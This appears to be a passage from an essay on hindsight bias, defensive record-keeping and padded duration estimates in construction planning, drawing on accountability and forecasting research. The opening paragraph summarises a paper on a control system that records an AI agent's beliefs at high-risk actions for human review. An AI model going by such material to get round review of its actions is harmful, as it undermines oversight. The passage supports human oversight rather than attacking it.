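A dated record preserves some of the facts that people tend to misremember. If an entry from March gives the chance of a 110-day delivery as 50%, a reviewer can't easily claim that everyone expected 110. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (Wang, 2026) describes a control system for AI agents that has a separate step for making such records. When an agent takes a high-risk action, the software records what the agent believed, expected or depended on at that moment, and whether a human approval could have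 stopped the action or the system could only observe it. The paper's tests measure how reliably the software sends actions to the right kind of review, not whether later reviewers judge more fairly.

There is good reason to doubt that a record is enough, because Baron and Hershey's participants had all the relevant information and were still influenced by the outcome. Asking people to argue for other outcomes works somewhat better than warning them about hindsight bias. Arkes and colleagues (1988) reduced the bias in neuropsychologists by having them give a reason why each possible diagnosis might have been correct. But the task has to be easy. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) found that people who had to list ten ways the British-Gurkha war could have ended differently showed more bias than those who listed two, apparently because they took the difficulty of finding ten as a sign that the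 outcome had been inevitable.

The surest protection against hindsight is a reviewer who doesn't know the outcome. The auditor can give independent schedulers everything in the record up to the day the parties signed and ask them for a duration for the generator. The schedulers should also receive files from projects that went well, because otherwise the request suggests that something went wrong. If most of them choose something near 110 days, the auditor has good evidence that 70 was unsound when the planner chose it. This requires trustworthy dates, because someone has to remove everything added to the record after the signing.

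### Padded plans and defensive records

One objection to this record-keeping is that planners who expect a reviewer to use their words against them will allow too much time for everything and record only what protects them. There is some support for this in medicine, where Studdert and colleagues (2005) surveyed 824 physicians in high-risk specialties in Pennsylvania and 93% said they practised defensive medicine, for instance by ordering unnecessary tests. These doctors were describing their own behaviour and had high insurance costs and a reason to complain about lawsuits, so they may have exaggerated, but the tendency is plausible.

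A contractor that had padded the generator's duration to 110 days would have lost its claim to 10 extra days for the late handover. Padding the structure by 10 days would have preserved the claim, because the structure would have stayed on the critical path, and would have given the contractor 10 hidden days to absorb its own mistakes. A cautious contractor therefore gains most by padding the tasks that determine the finish date, at least if it can still win the tender with a later date.

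Training can lead an AI planner to overestimate durations, just as career concerns can lead a human planner to do so. Suppose a vendor trains the planner with a penalty four times as large for each day of underestimation as for each day of overestimation. The planner then minimises its expected penalty by choosing a duration long enough for 4 ÷ (4 + 1) = 80% of cases. If the eight small generators in the purchase history each took 50 days and the four large ones 110, that duration is 110 days. With equal penalties it would be 50. The plan record should therefore state the probability of finishing within each estimated duration and list any safety allowance separately. If the record gives "60 days for the structure, plus 10 in reserve", a reviewer can treat the two figures differently.

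Lerner and Tetlock reviewed the experiments on accountability in 1999 and concluded that only some kinds lead people to think more carefully and self-critically. People are most likely to do so if they learn, before they form an opinion, that they will have to answer to a well-informed audience with a legitimate reason to ask. The audience should also care about accuracy and be more interested in how they decide than in the result, and its views should be unknown to them. People who have already committed themselves tend to look for arguments to defend their position. Accountability for results alone can also make them cling to a failing course of action.

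On this evidence, the bid manager should write down, before signing, the reason for accepting the 70 days, and should know that a later reviewer will ask whether it was reasonable at the time. A contractor that punishes managers for every late delivery will get defensive entries however it words its forms. Lerner and Tetlock's condition that the reviewer's views be unknown is hard to meet in construction, because everyone knows what the customer's lawyers will want to find.

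Judging only the process also has a weakness, because people can learn to perform the approved steps without getting better at estimating. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to different kinds of accountability in a ten-month tournament. Forecasters held accountable for their accuracy made better forecasts than those held accountable for their reasoning, and the gap grew over time. The latter were better at sharing what they knew, and holding forecasters accountable for both captured some of both benefits. The forecasters received frequent feedback on many questions, whereas a contractor may buy a large generator only once every few years.

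The two kinds of accountability suit different occasions. A single delivery is weak evidence of a planner's skill, so a reviewer in a dispute should ask what the evidence supported when the planner chose the figure. Over dozens of projects, luck largely averages out, and the contractor can compare the planner's estimates with the actual durations. The contractor should count overestimates as well as underestimates, because a planner held accountable only for lateness will learn to pad its estimates.
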